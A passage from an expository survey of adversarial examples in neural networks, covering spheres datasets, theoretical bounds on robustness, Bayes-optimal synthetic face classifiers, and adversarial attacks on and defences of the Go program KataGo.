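| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

The spheres are 0.3 apart, so if a network misclassifies one point in ten million, a typical point is closer to an error than to the other sphere, wherever the errors lie. Making errors 100,000 times rarer puts them only a little over twice as far away. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found that their errors were all about as far away as the formula allows. On this dataset, the only way to make a network much more robust is to make it more accurate.

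The bound guarantees little vulnerability in very accurate networks. The best boundary lies halfway between the spheres and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. By the same geometry, a network that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere must have an error within 0.15 of about 85% of that sphere's points. For a network with one error in ten million, the guaranteed share is only about 3%. The measured average distance to an error, 0.18, is also slightly above 0.15, but the attack searched only along the sphere, and closer errors may exist off it.

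### A perfect network, and how training can spoil it

A classifier with no errors at all escapes the bound, and one of the three designs achieved this. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, so its output has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input and a positive output means "outer sphere". This network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on unlimited data, all 500 coefficients were in that range. After training on only a million points, 325 of them were outside it, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about one in 10²⁰.

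Wrong coefficients do little harm on random points because they average out. Suppose half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4. A typical point on the inner sphere has its length spread evenly over the coordinates, so the sum is 0.8, below 1. On the outer sphere it is 0.8 × 1.69, or about 1.35, above 1. Random inner points almost never have enough of their length in the coordinates with a coefficient of 1.2 to raise the sum above 1, but an attacker can put it there by moving an inner point about 0.26 along the sphere.

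Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network on correctly labelled points, starting from a perfect set of coefficients. The average loss on new points kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. The training loss is lower when the network is more confident on typical points, and training can increase that confidence by pushing some coefficients out of the safe range.

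A different method can also learn a robust classifier for the spheres. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) linked every pair of training points closer than a set threshold. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. With a threshold slightly above 1.41, a new inner point links to all the inner training points and a new outer point links to none. They proved that this gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest number of examples, even if an attacker moves points by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375 here. That is only about a fifth of the average distance to an error that Gilmer and colleagues measured for their ReLU network.

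Networks have much more room to become robust on real images than on the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its error rate therefore can't explain why its errors were so close, and it could in principle become several times more robust without becoming more accurate.

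### When no classifier can be robust

*Adversarial Spheres* derives vulnerability from a classifier's ordinary errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such results from limits that apply to every classifier, which arise when an attacker can make the classes overlap. Suppose we pair cat images with dog images, and in 20% of the pairs the two images are within twice the attacker's budget of each other. The attacker can move both images in such a pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. Every classifier then has an error rate of at least 10% under attack.

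Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit of another kind for images whose n values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

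Here U is the class's highest probability density, which is 1 for images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. If two classes each fill half of the space evenly, U is 2, and a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of images. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, opposite corners of this space are about 55 apart, so this change is very small.

Photographs are far from evenly spread, which greatly weakens the result. Suppose that in one class's images each of the 3,072 values stays within half of its possible range. Then U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing for budgets below about 18, whereas most CIFAR-10 experiments use L2 budgets of 0.5 or less. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that their guarantee is weak for L-infinity attacks on images, and that a classifier could avoid it by answering "don't know" for most possible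 inputs. An attacker could still alter images so that the classifier answers "don't know", which would make it useless even if it gave no wrong answers.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters by itself. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. With standard training, networks for the larger images were much easier to fool. But they proved that the best possible robustness in L2 grows in exact proportion to the enlarged image's L2 norm, which doubles when the image's height and width double. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, so the extra fragility after standard training came from the training process.

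Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet with either kind of training, networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to photographs varying in more complicated ways than digits, which lowers U and tightens the limit. That is plausible, but the networks may also have been easier to fool because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the norm.

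### Data that permit a robust classifier

People classify photographs fairly robustly, which suggests that robust classifiers exist. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, attribute this to real data occupying only a small part of the space of possible images. They proved that if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 attacks of size ε, at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε), where n is the number of input dimensions.

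An attack that can move an input by up to ε is sure to fail only if the input lies at least ε inside the region where the classifier gives the right answer. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Removing the outer 0.1 of a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A robust classifier can exist only if nearly all of a class fits into the small part of its region that remains after a layer of thickness ε is removed.

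Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues added a condition on how far apart the classes are. Suppose each class has a region that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then there is a classifier whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns any input within ε of a class's region to that class, though inputs where these enlarged regions overlap need separate handling.

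One of their examples uses points on a high-dimensional sphere, a setting that Shafahi and colleagues also studied. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with all distances up to 0.1 equally likely, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Nearly all of the second class is then about a quarter of the way round the sphere from P. A classifier with its boundary at a distance of 0.2 from P is therefore robust to changes of almost 0.1 on nearly every input. The inevitability theorem does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable here, because the first class's density is unlimited near P.

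Pal and colleagues do not contradict the impossibility theorems, which cover data that are more spread out. People classify natural images robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that these images are concentrated. The inference is reasonable for small perturbations, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also misread some CIFAR-10 images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. The proof by Pal and colleagues also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier.

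Even when a robust classifier exists, it can be hard to find. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes learning problems in which enough data would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that works only from averages over the data can find it. In the same problems, an accurate but fragile classifier is quick to learn. Zhao also thinks the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

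### Faces whose best classifier is known

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for real photographs, so when a network is fragile, it is hard to tell whether the data or the training is to blame. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by generating realistic images from known probability distributions. Their procedure for each task was:

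1. Split real images into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling.
2. Fit each class with a mixture of many Gaussian clouds. Each cloud is nearly flat, varying mainly in ten directions for faces and six for digits.
3. Draw new training and test images from the two mixtures.
4. Compute the best possible classifier, which picks whichever class gives the image a higher probability density.

They made 12 datasets of faces and three of digit pairs. The images are somewhat blurry but recognisable. When tested on real photographs, networks trained on the synthetic faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real ones.

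The best classifier's robustness depends on how the clouds' widths compare. Suppose that in one direction the first class has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second a standard deviation of 1, with both centred on zero. The best classifier picks the first class only within about 0.03 of zero, so a tiny change in this direction makes it misclassify images from the first class. Richardson and Weiss proved that as the narrow class becomes narrower, almost all of its points come arbitrarily close to the boundary. If all clouds have the same spread and very little noise in their thin directions, the best classifier withstands almost any change smaller than half the distance between the classes. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions.

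They built a symmetric version, which gave every cloud the same small amount of noise, and an asymmetric version, which added one broad, noisy cloud to each class. For male and female faces, the average L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier was 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. Changes below about 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of around 3 visibly alter the face. So a classifier can be as accurate as possible and still be fragile, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, but only when the data have this kind of imbalance.

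Richardson and Weiss then trained other classifiers on the symmetric data, including support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. A linear SVM has a flat boundary. The kernel SVM they used compares an input with training examples by distance, so its boundary can curve. The table gives the average L2 change that fooled each classifier.

| Task | Best possible classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | Kernel SVM |
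|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digit 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digit 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network was at least 98% accurate on all 15 tasks, but it was more fragile than the best classifier on every one. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did training it longer.

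This design excludes several explanations. The labels are exact, so the network had no labelling errors to memorise. The researchers generated new images at every training step, up to a million in all. This rules out repeated fitting of a small training set and makes a shortage of data unlikely, especially since the kernel SVM learned a much more robust classifier from the same data. High dimension can't be the cause, since the best classifier and the kernel SVM worked in the same space. Accuracy doesn't require fragility either, because the most accurate classifier is robust.

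Other causes of the network's vulnerability remain possible. The network shrank its internal representation by skipping positions, which can cause aliasing. Gradient descent may have merged the clusters of each class into one fragile feature, as Frei and colleagues proved for two-layer networks on clustered data. The network may also have learned useful non-robust features that the best classifier doesn't need. Richardson and Weiss did not train a second network on the perturbed images, so their experiment doesn't show whether the perturbations contained useful patterns.

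The kernel SVM averaged about 95% accuracy on the synthetic faces, whereas the convolutional network was nearly perfect. Lower accuracy can't fully explain the SVM's robustness, since it reached 100% on the eyeglasses task and all three digit tasks. The averages above leave out the 4% to 26% of images on which the attack failed. A stronger attack might find smaller changes, although Richardson and Weiss got similar results when they repeated some tests with a slower, standard attack.

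Adversarial training with TRADES, a method with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, made the convolutional network robust at only one of the settings tried. At that setting, the network was much less accurate than either the best classifier or the kernel SVM.

On real photographs, the kernel SVM was again harder to fool than the convolutional network, both for five facial attributes and for ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. But it was about 7% less accurate on average on the CIFAR-10 pairs. Real photographs may contain the imbalances that the symmetric datasets lack, and the blurry synthetic faces may lack the fine textures that Ilyas and colleagues have in mind. The experiment therefore shows that convolutional networks can be unnecessarily fragile, but not that all of their fragility on photographs is unnecessary.

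Standard training on Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset made networks partly robust, but Richardson and Weiss suggest that their own tasks are harder. They recommend better regularisation, meaning explicit penalties that favour simpler or smoother solutions, rather than a return to kernel SVMs.

### Repairing Go programs

The game of Go offers a practical test of whether repairing a known fault makes a system robust. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent that beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones that it fails to protect from capture. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers learned to use the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

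In these attacks the opponent makes legal moves instead of small changes to an input, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Go should still be a favourable setting for a defence, because people can easily learn to avoid the cyclic trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also point out that an attacker has few options on each turn and that robust play need not weaken ordinary play. They examined three defences and trained new opponents against each.

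KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's self-play training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues designed the second, which alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case convolution caused the fault.

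The table shows how often new attacks won. KataGo's strength depends on how many search steps, called visits, it takes before each move. It is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
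| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained programs defended well against the attacks they had trained on, and after nine rounds the latest one beat all the earlier attackers in the series. But most of the new attacks were variations on the same trap, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, so the programs had evidently not learned the general idea of a ring. The "gift" attack was of a new kind. KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

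The defences made attacks harder. More search reduced the success of the December 2023 cyclic attack from 65% to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. Attacking still took much less computation than training the program. That attacker used less than 5% as much as had gone into the program it beat, and the last attacker in the series used 26%.

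The result for the vision transformer rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They still think a robust Go program may be possible, since training against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways to find attacks could produce a much more varied set of training games.

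### What each repair left behind

The table below lists the main faults, the effect of removing or reducing each one, and the vulnerability that remained. Most of the experiments changed only one fault, so they can't show what removing them all would do. The experiments on synthetic faces come closest to testing that. Percentages are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless otherwise noted.

| Fault | Effect of the repair | What remained |
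|---|---|---|
| Too little data, standard training | Carmon and colleagues used 11 times as many photographs, which slightly raised ordinary accuracy | 0% at 8/255 |
| Too little data, adversarial training | Wu and colleagues added generated images and raised robust accuracy from 56.85% to 73.77% at 8/255 | Errors on about 26% of attacked images |
| Wrong labels | Correct labels made Nakkiran's network for black and white squares robust | Probably most of the vulnerability on photographs, where ordinary labelling errors had little effect |
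| Overfitting in adversarial training | By stopping early, Rice and colleagues could reach up to 56.8% instead of 48.6% at 8/255 | Errors on at least 43% of attacked images |
| Features merged by gradient descent | Li, Pan and colleagues trained with ten labels instead of two, which improved robustness | 0% at 8/255 for Carmon and colleagues' standard network, which also learned from ten labels |
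| Superposition in the last layer | Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer from two dimensions to ten, which raised robust accuracy from 11.5% to 13.8% at 2/255 | Errors on about 86% of attacked images |
| Batch normalisation | Galloway and colleagues removed it from a VGG8 and raised robust accuracy from 35.7% to 52.9% for changes of about two brightness steps | Errors on about 47% of attacked images |
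| Blind spots of a single network | Sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 | 0.7% at 5/255 |
| Non-robust features in the training images | Ilyas and colleagues filtered them out and raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at an L2 budget of 0.25 | 2.0% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, as Crawford and colleagues found |
| Careless image resizing | Averaging all the pixels in each block stops the attack | Ordinary adversarial examples |
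| Wrong labels, scarce data and a conflict between accuracy and robustness | Richardson and Weiss excluded all three with symmetric synthetic faces | L2 changes of about 0.8 to 1.0 fooled the convolutional network on the three face tasks above |
| Known exploits in Go | Retrained programs beat most of the attackers they had trained against | New attackers won up to 56% of games against retrained programs at 65,536 visits, as Tseng and colleagues found |
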